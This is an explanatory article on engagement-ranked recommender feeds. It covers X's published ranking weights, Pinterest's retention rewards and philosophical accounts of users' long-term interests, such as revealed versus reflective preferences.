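# Engagement-optimising recommender systems and users' long-term interests

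## What recommender systems do and what they are accused of

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Recommender systems choose what appears on the opening screens of YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, and suggest films on Netflix and goods on Amazon. Unlike search engines, they usually work without a query. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, point to news as a case where this helps, since nobody can search for an event they have not heard of.

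Recommender systems are older than social media. Amazon launched the first widely known large one in the late 1990s, suggesting products that other buyers of the same item had also bought, and Netflix followed in 2000, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Social networks adopted them in earnest only in the 2010s. They use them to fill the feed, the ordered stream of items that a user scrolls through. Instagram alone reached 2 billion daily users in 2026, according to its owner, Meta, in its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026).

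Most large platforms order their feeds mainly by predictions of what each person will click, watch or reply to. Critics say this steers people away from what they would want on reflection, although nobody at the companies intended this.

### One evening on a video app

Suppose a woman opens TikTok, watches a cooking video to the end, likes a clip of a dog, and swipes past a football highlight after two seconds. According to TikTok's published outline of its recommendation system, the system uses each of these actions as a signal. It also uses the accounts she follows, her region, her language setting and her phone's operating system.

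The software then gathers a large number of videos that have passed moderation and predicts how likely she is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip each one, or mark it "Not interested", and how long she will watch it. It combines these predictions into one score per video and sorts the videos by score. The top ones go into her feed, after a check that replaces videos too similar to their neighbours, such as those using the same sound. According to TikTok, the software gives more weight to whether a user finishes a longer video than to whether she lives in the same country as the person who made it.

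Much of the prediction is based on other people's behaviour. If two users have engaged with the same two videos, the system may predict that one will also engage with a third video from the other's history, without anyone having to know why the three go together. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but their expertise mainly helps with designing the apps' interfaces, and the Knight First Amendment Institute describes the ranking software itself as largely limited to finding patterns in behavioural data. That 2023 description is now slightly out of date, because Meta runs every public post in Instagram's main feed and in Reels, its short-video section, through a large language model that labels features such as topic and tone, and uses those labels in the ranking.

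By half past nine the woman's feed has more cooking in it and no football. At eleven she is still watching, although she had planned to watch for twenty minutes. The system now has two more hours of behaviour to learn from, but none of the signals on TikTok's list, which the company calls non-exhaustive, reflects how long she had planned to watch.

These records grow quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of over half a million videos. Even so, the predictions are poor for any single item. On most platforms, the chance that a user engages with a recommended post is below 1%, and on TikTok it is a little over 5%. The software is better at predicting aggregate behaviour, such as which videos will become widely popular and which small audience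 will like an obscure one.

### Five terms

*Engagement* is recorded behaviour: clicks, watch time, likes, replies and return visits. People in the industry usually count return visits separately, as retention.

An *objective* is the quantity that engineers build a ranking system to maximise. YouTube's has been expected watch time, so that a video which a viewer opens and abandons after a minute earns one minute. The word is slippery, though. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a paper that grew out of a workshop of platform staff and academics, separate four things that people may mean when they say that a platform maximises something:

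- a goal for the whole company or a team, such as revenue or the number of daily users;
- a team's target over six to twelve months, which it measures against a group of users who did not get the new features;
- the figures that decide whether a new feature launches, usually after a test of one or two weeks;
- the terms in the ranking formula, such as the estimated probability of a click.

A company can therefore pursue satisfied users at the top and clicks at the bottom, and describe itself truthfully either way.

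A *proxy* is a quantity measured in place of one that matters but can't be measured directly. YouTube once used clicks as a proxy for interest. Cristos Goodrow, who spent over a decade building the system, explained on YouTube's blog that a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights would click on a promising thumbnail, find someone in a bedroom talking about the match, and click again. The system counted each click as a success, even when the video disappointed the viewer. In 2012 the company added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time was also a flawed proxy. Goodrow admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube now also asks a sample of viewers to rate what they watched and trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings.

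*Revealed preference* is the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. Goodrow uses it to defend clicks: "you wouldn't click on something you don't want to watch." Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, relied on the same assumption in July 2026 when she told investors that reshares and time spent strongly indicate a good match between content and user. A *reflective preference*, by contrast, is what a person wants, or wants to want, after considering the matter. At eleven o'clock the woman's revealed preference is for another video, but her reflective preference may be for sleep.

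A *randomised platform test*, or A/B test, randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares what the groups do. Because the assignment is random, a difference between large groups is very probably caused by the version. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which YouTube ranked sensational, low-quality videos lower. After three weeks, users in the test were watching 0.5% less than the comparison group, but by three months they were watching more. Launch tests usually last one or two weeks, so a launch test would probably have counted against the change.

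### Why platforms rank by engagement

Engagement data are plentiful. Goodrow estimated that YouTube's system learned from more than 80 billion pieces of information a day, most of which viewers supplied without effort. But surveys cover a small fraction of users and of the items they see.

Engagement also gives feedback on every item within seconds. A company may care whether its users are content next year, but its software has to pick a video now, and the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that there is no good way to trace such a small choice to its long-term result.

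Companies also have financial reasons to optimise for engagement. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta earned $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion in revenue, or about 98%, from advertising on its apps. Li named two main drivers of that revenue: delivering engaging experiences and monetising the engagement. A change she called the company's largest single ranking improvement yet for Reels raised sessions on Instagram by 0.15%, a gain worth reporting to investors only because the service has billions of users. According to *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group on recommender systems, more time on the app lets companies show more advertisements and collect more data for targeting them, product teams are rewarded for short-term gains in usage, and investors favour companies that can deliver large audiences.

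The link to advertising is often indirect. Stray and colleagues note that separate systems with different objectives often handle posts and advertisements, so the system that ranks posts need not include revenue in its objective. It supplies the attention that the company then sells. Among other business models, subscription services need to keep their subscribers, while online shops have gone furthest in optimising directly for profit.

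Finally, engagement is often a fair sign of interest. People who watch twenty minutes of tennis highlights and a few seconds of match commentary probably prefer the highlights. The evidence on whether people come back is firmer. Several platforms have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for long periods. Cunningham and colleagues report that those users spent substantially less time on the service and returned less often than users of the ordinary feed, and that the gap lasted months or years. The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary feeds used many factors besides predicted engagement, and the chronological feeds had some quality filters.

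### What users gain

Before personalisation, YouTube ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page, so a person who mostly watched cooking videos might open the site to sport and pop music. Goodrow recalls that few people watched those videos and that most viewing came from searches and links on other sites. Personalised recommendations later led his son to animated explanations that helped him understand linear algebra. In another of Goodrow's examples, a tennis fan might discover jazz because other people who like the same tennis videos also like jazz. People who make unusual things also benefit, because the system can find the few thousand people who will care about them.

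Some selection is unavoidable. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so the order of posts determined, in practice, which ones people missed. Showing the newest posts first is also a form of selection, and Moehring and colleagues object that it rewards spam-like behaviour. Users can adjust their recommendations to some extent. TikTok lets them filter out keywords or reset their feed, and Instagram now accepts written instructions about what to show. However, Cunningham and colleagues found that people often make little use of such controls.

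### The charge

The accusation has been made in court as well as in journals. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle with 48 American states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). That dispute concerned young people and social media in general, whereas the argument against engagement ranking is more specific and covers adults too. It has four premises.

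1. Feeds rank items largely by predicted engagement.
2. Engagement and users' long-term interests come apart in predictable ways.
3. Ranking changes what users do, and perhaps what they want.
4. Steering people against their interests is wrong even when it is unintended.

If all four hold, platforms that rank by engagement wrong their users. A defender of the platforms needs to defeat only one of them.

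Whether feeds rank posts largely by predicted engagement is a factual question, and the answer depends on what "largely" means. Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, LinkedIn and Reddit all moved from chronological or other methods to ranking by predicted engagement. But real systems also contain rules on quality, variety and safety, and YouTube says its system aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. If that statement is taken at face value, the claim does not fit YouTube.

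Critics hold that engagement is a biased measure of users' interests. Every proxy sometimes errs, but random errors would tend to cancel out over an evening, so the criticism depends on the errors leaning in one direction. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the platform's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Goodrow disputes this for YouTube, where he had seen no evidence that such material is more engaging on average. Regret is another possible sign of bias. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), which models people whose choices in the moment conflict with what they actually want, starts from the observation that many users seem to regret the time they spend on platforms. Whether regret is the right test depends on what is good for a person, and philosophers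 disagree about that.

Recommender systems can only be accused of steering users if ranking changes what users do or want. The weaker claim is that it changes what they do. With a different order of videos, for example, the woman might have put her phone down at twenty past nine. The stronger claim is that ranking causes a *preference shift*, a change in what a user wants that is caused by what the system showed. Such a shift can be harmless. YouTube recommended the video-maker Tyler Oakley to Goodrow's daughter because people who shared one of her tastes also watched him, and she became such a fan that the family took her to meet him. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, worries about the same process running in a loop, where people's behaviour becomes training data for the software that decides what they see, and what they see affects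 how they behave next.

The last premise is a moral one, and it is less obvious than it looks. People who complain of manipulation usually have in mind someone who planned it. Lerman describes the misalignment of feeds as "functional, not intended": the systems predict and raise engagement, as their engineers built them to do, and the harm comes from the difference between engagement and what users value. The case matters to the ethics of technology because the technology shapes people's conduct without anyone having chosen that conduct as good. The manager who approves a ranking change sees that sessions have risen by a fraction of a percent, and has no view about whether a particular woman should be awake at eleven. A critic who thinks she has been wronged must therefore find fault with something other than a plan, perhaps a company's failure to look for effects it could have foreseen.

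## How feeds turn predicted engagement into a ranking

X, called Twitter until 2023, publishes much of its ranking code, so it is the easiest place to check whether feeds rank posts largely by predicted engagement. Its "For You" feed mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from accounts they don't. When Twitter first released code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* described its algorithm as a standard engagement-prediction system of the kind most major platforms use.

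### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

When someone opens the app, X's servers look up which accounts they follow and what they have recently liked, replied to or shared. The servers then collect candidate posts, taking recent posts by followed accounts from one store and using two models to find posts by strangers. According to the documentation of X's code (X, 2026), one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and the other turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and keeps the posts with the highest totals. For a user with the numbers (0.9, 0.1), a post with (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.74 and a post with (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18. Real lists are far longer, and nobody decides in advance what each entry stands for.

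This leaves a few thousand candidates, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's walk-through of the code that X released in August 2026. The software removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has seen, and anything from accounts they have blocked or muted.

A larger model, which X adapted from xAI's language model Grok, then estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost or report each remaining post, copy its link, and follow or mute its author. It also predicts how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. JOPR counts about sixty such predictions. The model scores each post separately, using the user's history but no information about the other candidates.

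The software combines the predictions into one score for each post and then adjusts it. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so that one busy account can't fill the feed. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. The software then spreads out similar posts. The top 50 go through a last check for spam, violence and the like, and the user gets 35 of them, which leaves spares to replace any that fail. After the ranking, X inserts advertisements and suggested accounts, and may move posts so that no advertisement appears beside unsuitable content.

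The system logs what the user does next and adds it to their history for the next request. Engineers also use these logs to retrain the models. The logs have a large gap, though, because they contain no responses to posts that users never saw. A new author whom the model underrates might therefore be shown to few people, which leaves little data to correct the error. X partly makes up for this by moving a little-seen post from a small account up to around fifteenth place in the feed.

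### The formula

The step that combines the predictions is short enough to write out:

score(x) = Σₐ wₐ × pₐ(x)

Here pₐ(x) is the predicted probability that this user will take action *a* on item *x*, and wₐ is the weight of that action. The software multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results. Models trained on past behaviour estimate the probabilities, and the company chooses the weights.

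Suppose the system is choosing between two posts. Post A, a photograph of a friend's new kitchen, has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. Post B, a complaint about cyclists, has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a reply. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, the scores are:

- A: 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20
- B: 0.04 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.34

B ranks first. If the company lowers the weight of a reply to 1, A ranks first instead, by 0.11 to 0.07. The posts tie at 0.13 when the weight is 3, with A ahead below that weight and B ahead above it. The user, the posts and the predictions are the same throughout, so the order depends only on the weight.

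Only the ratios between weights matter for the order. Doubling all of them doubles every score and leaves the feed as it was.

In X's August 2026 code, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234. JOPR explains that these weights multiply predictions about one viewer. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received, so people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels out 468 likes. Reports are also very rare, and a rare action needs a large weight to have any effect. If the model predicts a one in 100,000 chance that a viewer will report a post, the post loses about 0.002 points, while a 2% chance of a like adds 0.01.

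Negative weights can still decide the order. With the August weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for an ordinary reply, B beats A by 0.17 to 0.10. But according to the analyst Peter Mick, who read the same code, it gave "not interested" a weight of −43.2. A half-percent chance that the viewer will mark B "not interested" would therefore lower B's score by 0.216, to below zero, and X's software ranks posts with negative scores behind every post with a positive score.

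### Watch time, comments and the weights on X

Some objectives, such as the expected watch time that YouTube adopted in 2012, multiply a probability by an amount. For example, a viewer might have a 10% chance of opening one video, which they would watch for one minute, and a 4% chance of opening another, which they would watch for eight. Ranking by clicks puts the first video higher, but ranking by expected watch time puts the second higher, because its expected watch time is 0.32 minutes and the first video's is 0.10.

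Facebook changed its weights in 2018, when it announced that its feed would favour posts likely to start exchanges between people, which it called "meaningful social interactions". Internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, made public in 2021 showed that the formula gave substantial comments and reshares many times the weight of a like. In the example above, this would mean raising the reply weight, which helps the complaint about cyclists rank higher. Mark Zuckerberg had warned that the change would probably reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Replies and time spent are both forms of engagement, so a company can accept less of one to get more of the other and still rank by engagement.

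In March 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Engineers changed the weights so often that they kept them in a file separate from the code. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with. A predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the release "highly redacted".

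The 2023 formula gave friendly and hostile replies the same weight, so a post likely to provoke the viewer into an angry reply got the same credit as one likely to draw a thoughtful answer. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a personal analysis of the older code, concludes that Twitter amplified conflict without intending to, since fifty angry replies would lift a post above a helpful explanation. The analysis mistakenly treats the score as a count of replies already received, when it was based on how likely the viewer was to reply. Its main point still holds because the formula ignored the tone of the predicted reply.

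All these figures are now history. X replaced the old system with the Grok-based one and published code for it in January 2026, when Musk, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, called the algorithm "dumb" and promised updates every four weeks. X's documentation from May 2026 gives the formula without any values for the weights. The release in August did include them. Social Media Today was sceptical of that release, since Musk had made similar promises in 2023 and the code published then was partial and went without updates. This time the updates have come. According to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, these were among the weights in early December 2026:

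| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reply to an original post, where user and author follow each other | 20 |
| Copy the post's link | 20 |
| Send the post in a private message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Like | 0.708 |
| Click | 0.274 |
| Bookmark | 0 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Measured in likes, the penalty for "not interested" fell from about 86 in August to about 79 in December. Mick presents the penalty as growing from its August weight of −43.2, but the weight of a like rose proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708.

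X has also started labelling posts that seem designed to provoke replies. Its description of the label says "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post". Mick thinks X already excludes these predicted replies but can't confirm it, because one of the switches is missing from the public code.

Another change, the addition of viewing time, goes the opposite way. In 2023 X's formula apparently did not predict whether a user would pause on a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed this, arguing that such predictions favour trashy material that people can't help staring at. By August 2026 the formula included viewing time, at 0.004 points a second. Even this small weight can matter, because the chance of a like is usually small too. Ten predicted seconds add 0.04 points, four times as much as a 2% chance of a like. JOPR cautions against reading the coefficients as exchange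 rates, since the real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions.

X, then, does rank posts largely by predicted engagement. Apart from the rules on variety, safety and small accounts, a post's score consists of predictions about what the user will do. The main qualification is that some of those actions, such as tapping "not interested", express a judgement, and predicting them lowers the post's score.

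There is less evidence about other companies. TikTok's outline of its system, for example, has no comparable table of weights. Even X's disclosure isn't enough to determine how the feed affects people, because the records of behaviour used to train the algorithm are private. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that these data matter much more than the code, since two different algorithms trained on the same records will act more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets.

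### Ranking for return visits

A formula that scores each post by the user's immediate reaction does not account for whether they will open the app next week, which companies care about a great deal. In a 2019 post on the blog of TensorFlow, the machine-learning software they used, Twitter's engineers reported that people had more conversations and were more likely to come back when Twitter put the most relevant posts first. They attributed this to people finding Twitter "more useful, informative, and fun", and said that user surveys also showed higher satisfaction.

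Pinterest, where people collect images, or "pins", for projects such as weddings and kitchens, has tried to build return visits into the ranking itself. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, begin with the ideal objective. Let Rₜ be 1 if the user comes back and is active within a set period after recommendation *t*, and 0 if not. The system should then maximise the expected value of:

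R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number of at most 1, and the further it is below 1, the less the later returns count.

This sum is hard to optimise directly because returns are infrequent, come late, and can't easily be traced to a particular pin. One approach is reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequences of choices bring the most reward in the long run. It needs enormous amounts of data, and a system that plans ahead might also increase its reward by changing what its users want.

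Pinterest's engineers used a simpler method, looking for behaviour within a single visit that predicts later returns. They took users who had been active on at most one day in each of two successive weeks, recorded what they did the next day, and checked who was active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. About 4% of them became that active. Given one user who made this change and one who didn't, their model could identify the one who did 65 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

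Heavy clicking at first seemed to predict that a person would become a regular user. Once the engineers adjusted for how many pins a person had seen and for that person's own habits, more clicking went with a lower chance of becoming a regular. Saving pins went with a higher chance both before and after the adjustment. These are only correlations. Someone who has just got engaged to be married, for example, will save a lot of pins and come back for months, whatever the ranking does.

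The engineers turned these findings into extra rewards. One adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation during the same visit, discounting later ones by a factor of γ per step. If a save is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, saves at the first and third steps after a recommendation give a reward of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. Another is a penalty for when someone enlarges a pin and leaves it almost at once. Models predict these outcomes for each pin, and the predictions go into the same weighted sum as the likelihood of a click.

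Randomised platform tests give better evidence than the correlations. Rewarding downloads and screenshots raised the number of "successful sessions" by 0.36%, time in the app by 0.10% and weekly users by about 0.1%. For the penalty on abandoned pins, the engineers first used a one-second threshold for everybody, and the totals for the home feed improved. Longer measurement showed that less regular users were engaging less and returning less often. After the engineers lowered the threshold to half a second for those users, a month-long test found gains for both groups, and people hid and reported fewer pins.

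Wang and colleagues call their target "long-term user value", but they measure only behaviour. They count a session as successful if it includes at least one action such as a search, save or click. Their other main measures are time spent and the number of people active each day, week or month. "Long-term" describes how far ahead the company looks, and none of these measures tracks whether what people did was good for them.

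Retention is nevertheless a better proxy than clicks in one respect. A system that optimises for return visits will detect when a feed annoys people enough that they leave, but not when someone regrets the evening and comes back anyway. The woman who stayed on TikTok until eleven may open it again the next night because she learned to make dumplings, or because she is tired and it is the first icon on her phone. She counts as one returning user in both cases, and telling them apart would require asking her.

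### What ranking doesn't control

Ranking is only part of what keeps people on an app. Stray and colleagues distinguish the selection of content from the way a platform displays it, the controls it offers and the other ways of finding things, such as search. Autoplay, which starts the video ranked next without a tap, and infinite scroll, which removes the bottom of the page, are both part of the interface.

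We can separate the effect of the ranking from that of the endless stream by imagining a change to only one of them. TikTok could show the woman the same videos in the same order but stop after twenty minutes to ask whether she wants to go on. If she then went to bed, the ranking alone would not have been enough to keep her up. TikTok could instead keep the endless stream but sort the videos by date, and she might get bored at a quarter past nine.

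The interface determines which actions a user can take, and so which ones the models can learn to predict. Without a "not interested" button, for example, the ranking formula could not include a term for pressing it. Autoplay also makes viewing figures harder to interpret, because a video may play to the end with nobody watching.

A phone notification is an interface feature, but software may choose its content by ranking possible messages. When Pinterest added its longer-term rewards to the model that ranks notifications, weekly users rose by about 0.11%.

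The distinction affects what researchers can learn from an experiment. A trial that pays people to leave Facebook removes the ranking, the endless scroll, the notifications and their friends' posts together, so a change in how they feel might come from any of them. If a trial instead switches people to a chronological feed, the ranking changes but the endless scroll remains.

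## What counts as a user's long-term interest

A claim that a feed works against its users' long-term interests requires an account of what those interests are. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being, or what is ultimately good for a person, into three groups, which Derek Parfit set out in 1984. Hedonists hold that the best life has the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that people do well when they get what they want. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. For feeds, it helps to split desire theories into those based on what people choose and those based on what they would endorse on reflection, because people may choose videos they would not endorse. A platform would have to measure something different for each of the resulting four accounts.

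### What users choose

The simplest account equates what is good for people with what they choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, economists moved towards this view because pleasure and pain are in people's heads and hard to measure, whereas choices are visible. Economists also distrust what people say. Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* gives the example of people who say they would pay more for healthy food but order the cheap burger at every meal.

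A platform that accepts this account can keep measuring clicks, watch time and return visits. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, describe a related view as dominant in writing about recommender systems. On that view, the software estimates people's preferences, and satisfying those preferences makes people better off. Khosrowi and Beck argue that recommender systems lack a coherent justification based on satisfying preferences.

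The same action can fit many different desires. In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen argued that nobody can work out a person's preferences just by watching what they do. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, gives the example of a smoker lighting a cigarette, who may be enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Brown applies the argument to a user who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. The user may like such videos, or a flashy opening may have caught their eye even though they think such videos are a waste of time. They may be watching out of hatred, or may have stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking. Flashy openings are a more serious problem than interruptions, because interruptions happen during good and bad videos alike, while people who make videos can learn to produce more flashy openings.

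### The documentary in the queue

People's choices can also conflict with each other. A person chooses *time-inconsistently* if they rank the same options differently depending on whether the choice takes effect now or later. Suppose a documentary is worth 2 units of enjoyment while you watch it and 8 units of benefit afterwards, an action film is worth 6 and 1, and you count anything in the future at half its value. Tonight the documentary is worth 2 + 4 = 6 and the action film 6 + 0.5 = 6.5, so you watch the action film. If you choose for next week instead, both the enjoyment and the benefit are in the future, so you halve both. The documentary is then worth 5 and the action film 3.5, so you pick the documentary. Economists call this extra weight on the present *present bias*, and some model it as a conflict between two selves.

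Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for this pattern in 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian DVD-by-post company, between March and June 2006. Customers paid a flat monthly fee, kept three discs at home for as long as they liked and listed the films they wanted next in an online queue. They added films to the queue to watch in the future, and chose from the discs at home what to watch that evening.

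The researchers paid 145 American volunteers to score films on how much they felt they should watch them and how much they wanted to. They used the scores of 500 films to estimate scores for the whole catalogue from features such as genre and age. The strongest "should" film was *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 documentary about the war in New Guinea.

Customers kept "should" films longer. The researchers estimated that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* 17% longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, or about a day and a half. They also examined 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other. The second film came back first in 13.3% of the pairs where the first was more of a "should" film than the second, and in 11.3% of the pairs where it was less of one.

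These differences are small. When the researchers analysed customers one by one, only 55% tended to keep "should" films longer, compared with about half expected by chance. The delay may also be sensible, if people keep a serious film at hand for the rare evening when they are in the mood for it. Milkman and colleagues reply that the extra delay shrank as customers gained experience, which would be expected if people were learning not to procrastinate. But experienced customers may simply have become better at picking serious films that suited them. The researchers also asked 121 people why they had returned DVDs out of order. About 64% said the "want" film was more appealing when the moment came, and 31% said they were saving the other one for the right mood.

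The study is still a problem for revealed preference, because the queue and the return dates both record customers' choices but imply different preferences. Neither record shows which film was better for the customer. A feed mostly records choices about the next few minutes, so a system trained on those records will learn little about what people want when they plan ahead.

What people pick also depends on what else is available. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) report that one of them ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight.

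### What users endorse on reflection

Many critics of feeds now use vocabulary from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as watch another video, and a *second-order desire* is a desire to have a particular desire. In one of Frankfurt's examples, described in teaching notes from Pomona College, a doctor wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug to understand them, but does not want to take the drug. If he also wanted the craving to move him to act, he would have what Frankfurt calls a *second-order volition*.

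Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes the desire did not move him to take it. His willing addict has the same craving and is delighted with it. Their behaviour might be identical, so a system that learned only from behaviour would treat them alike.

Frankfurt was writing about free will, and it is a further step to say that people are better off when they act on desires they endorse. A platform that accepted this claim would have to ask people what they want from their feed, preferably when they aren't scrolling. In *Compass* (2026), an experimental system for video feeds, users name a kind of content and mark it "See More" or "Avoid".

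Parfit offered one reason to give these answers more weight than a hundred clicks. He imagined a free, unlimited drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, and severe suffering if the person doesn't take it. Someone who starts taking it will satisfy a strong desire every day, but it is hard to see any reason to start. If there is none, adding up satisfied desires is the wrong method, and a preference about one's life as a whole, such as not wanting to be an addict, should count for more than the daily cravings.

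### How life feels, and what is good regardless

A hedonist would ask a platform to find out how people feel, both while they use it and afterwards, because an enjoyable evening may not make up for a miserable morning. The platform would also need to know how people would have felt doing something else.

Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, make a similar comparison for software that suggests outings, subtracting the burden of the journey from the enjoyment of the visit. Under one rule, the software suggests a place only if the user's enjoyment will probably at least match that burden. Under another, it does so only if the user is unlikely to regret missing a better alternative. If no place passes, the software is allowed to suggest nothing. They tested these rules on simulated travellers because nobody can observe how a real person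 would have felt had they chosen differently.

Robert Nozick's experience machine is a well-known objection to hedonism. The machine would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, and you would never know that they weren't real. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because people want to do things as well as feel as if they had done them.

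Objective list theories avoid this problem. A platform that adopted one might measure how much its users sleep, how often they see friends and whether they learn anything. Critics usually object that these theories are elitist, because they imply that something can be good for people who neither enjoy nor want it. Some philosophers therefore combine the accounts, so that knowledge, for example, benefits a person only if they also enjoy or want it.

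### Four hard cases

An activity can serve a user's long-term interest without being self-improvement. Suppose a nurse wants to watch an hour of silly animal videos after a twelve-hour shift. The volunteers in the DVD study would probably have scored these as pure "want". But she may endorse the hour wholeheartedly, it may leave her happier than anything else she has the energy for, and an objective list can include rest.

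Whether a recommendation serves a user's long-term interest can depend on what the user would otherwise do. Anwar and colleagues contrast a person who would otherwise spend their free time doomscrolling with a student who is putting off revision for an important exam. Good videos help the doomscroller, but it may be best to recommend nothing to the student. Likewise, a nurse who watches recommended videos loses little if she would otherwise have watched television, but more if she would otherwise have slept.

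Suppose a man regrets every session of watching videos but comes back every night. If his choices determine what is in his interest, he is doing well. He resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict only if he objects to his desire to watch. He may be happy to want the videos and mind only that he is tired at work, in which case he would benefit from ending the session earlier but not from better videos. His regret could also be mistaken if, by morning, he notices his tiredness but has forgotten how much he laughed. A hedonist would therefore want reports from both the session and the next morning.

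A fourteen-year-old presents a different problem because her reflective preferences are still forming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He turns down work outside the monastery as a cook or gardener because he has no idea what either life would be like. A teenager's idea of her ideal feed may be limited in the same way.

Asking a user what she wants may create the preference. Brown imagines a lawyer who realises that she wants to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. Recommendations can have a similar effect. Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. If Netflix had shown her only what she asked for, she might have realised it later or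 not at all.

A teenager may have no settled reflective preference for a platform to follow. An objective standard is more appealing in her case, since sleep, friends and exposure to a range of interests will probably be good for her whatever she turns out to want. Some philosophers think that we need a different theory of well-being for children than for adults.

The last case is a man who had no interest in wristwatches until his feed showed him some. Two years later he collects them and is glad he found them. By his present standards the feed did him good, but by his earlier ones it led him to waste a lot of money. His being glad doesn't settle which standards to use, because the feed may have led him to approve of the hobby as well as to want it. But every taste has a cause, and the Pomona College notes raise the same worry about upbringing.

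The philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks what makes a desire fully a person's own, in the sense of being part of who they are. For a collector, one test is whether he would still endorse his hobby if he knew how he came to take it up. Another is how the hobby affects his life, such as whether he has made friends through it or only bought things.

### Who is the platform to overrule a choice?

If what people choose is not always what is best for them, a platform could sometimes serve them better by not showing them things they would click on. But this could be called paternalistic. Adults are entitled to decide how to spend an evening, and a company that knows them mainly through their clicks and earns money from their attention is badly placed to decide for them.

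The charge of paternalism seems most damaging to objective-list theories of well-being, but a theory of what is good for people doesn't give anyone permission to impose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can hold highly elitist views about the good life and still oppose all interference with other people's choices.

Critics of engagement ranking can also reply that no ranking is neutral. A feed has to put something first, and ranking by predicted clicks favours a user's momentary impulses over her earlier plans. A platform therefore has to adopt some standard, but it doesn't follow that all standards are equally respectful. Hiding a video that a user has searched for by name is more intrusive than changing what comes next when she hasn't asked for anything in particular.

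A stronger reply is that the standard can come from the user. If the woman who planned to watch TikTok for twenty minutes had told the app her plan, the app would be following her instructions by stopping after twenty minutes.

People's reflective answers may not be a better guide to their long-term interests than their clicks, because people like to appear well informed, both to researchers and to themselves. A Quickflix queue might list the films that customers really wanted to see, or the films they liked to think of themselves as watching.

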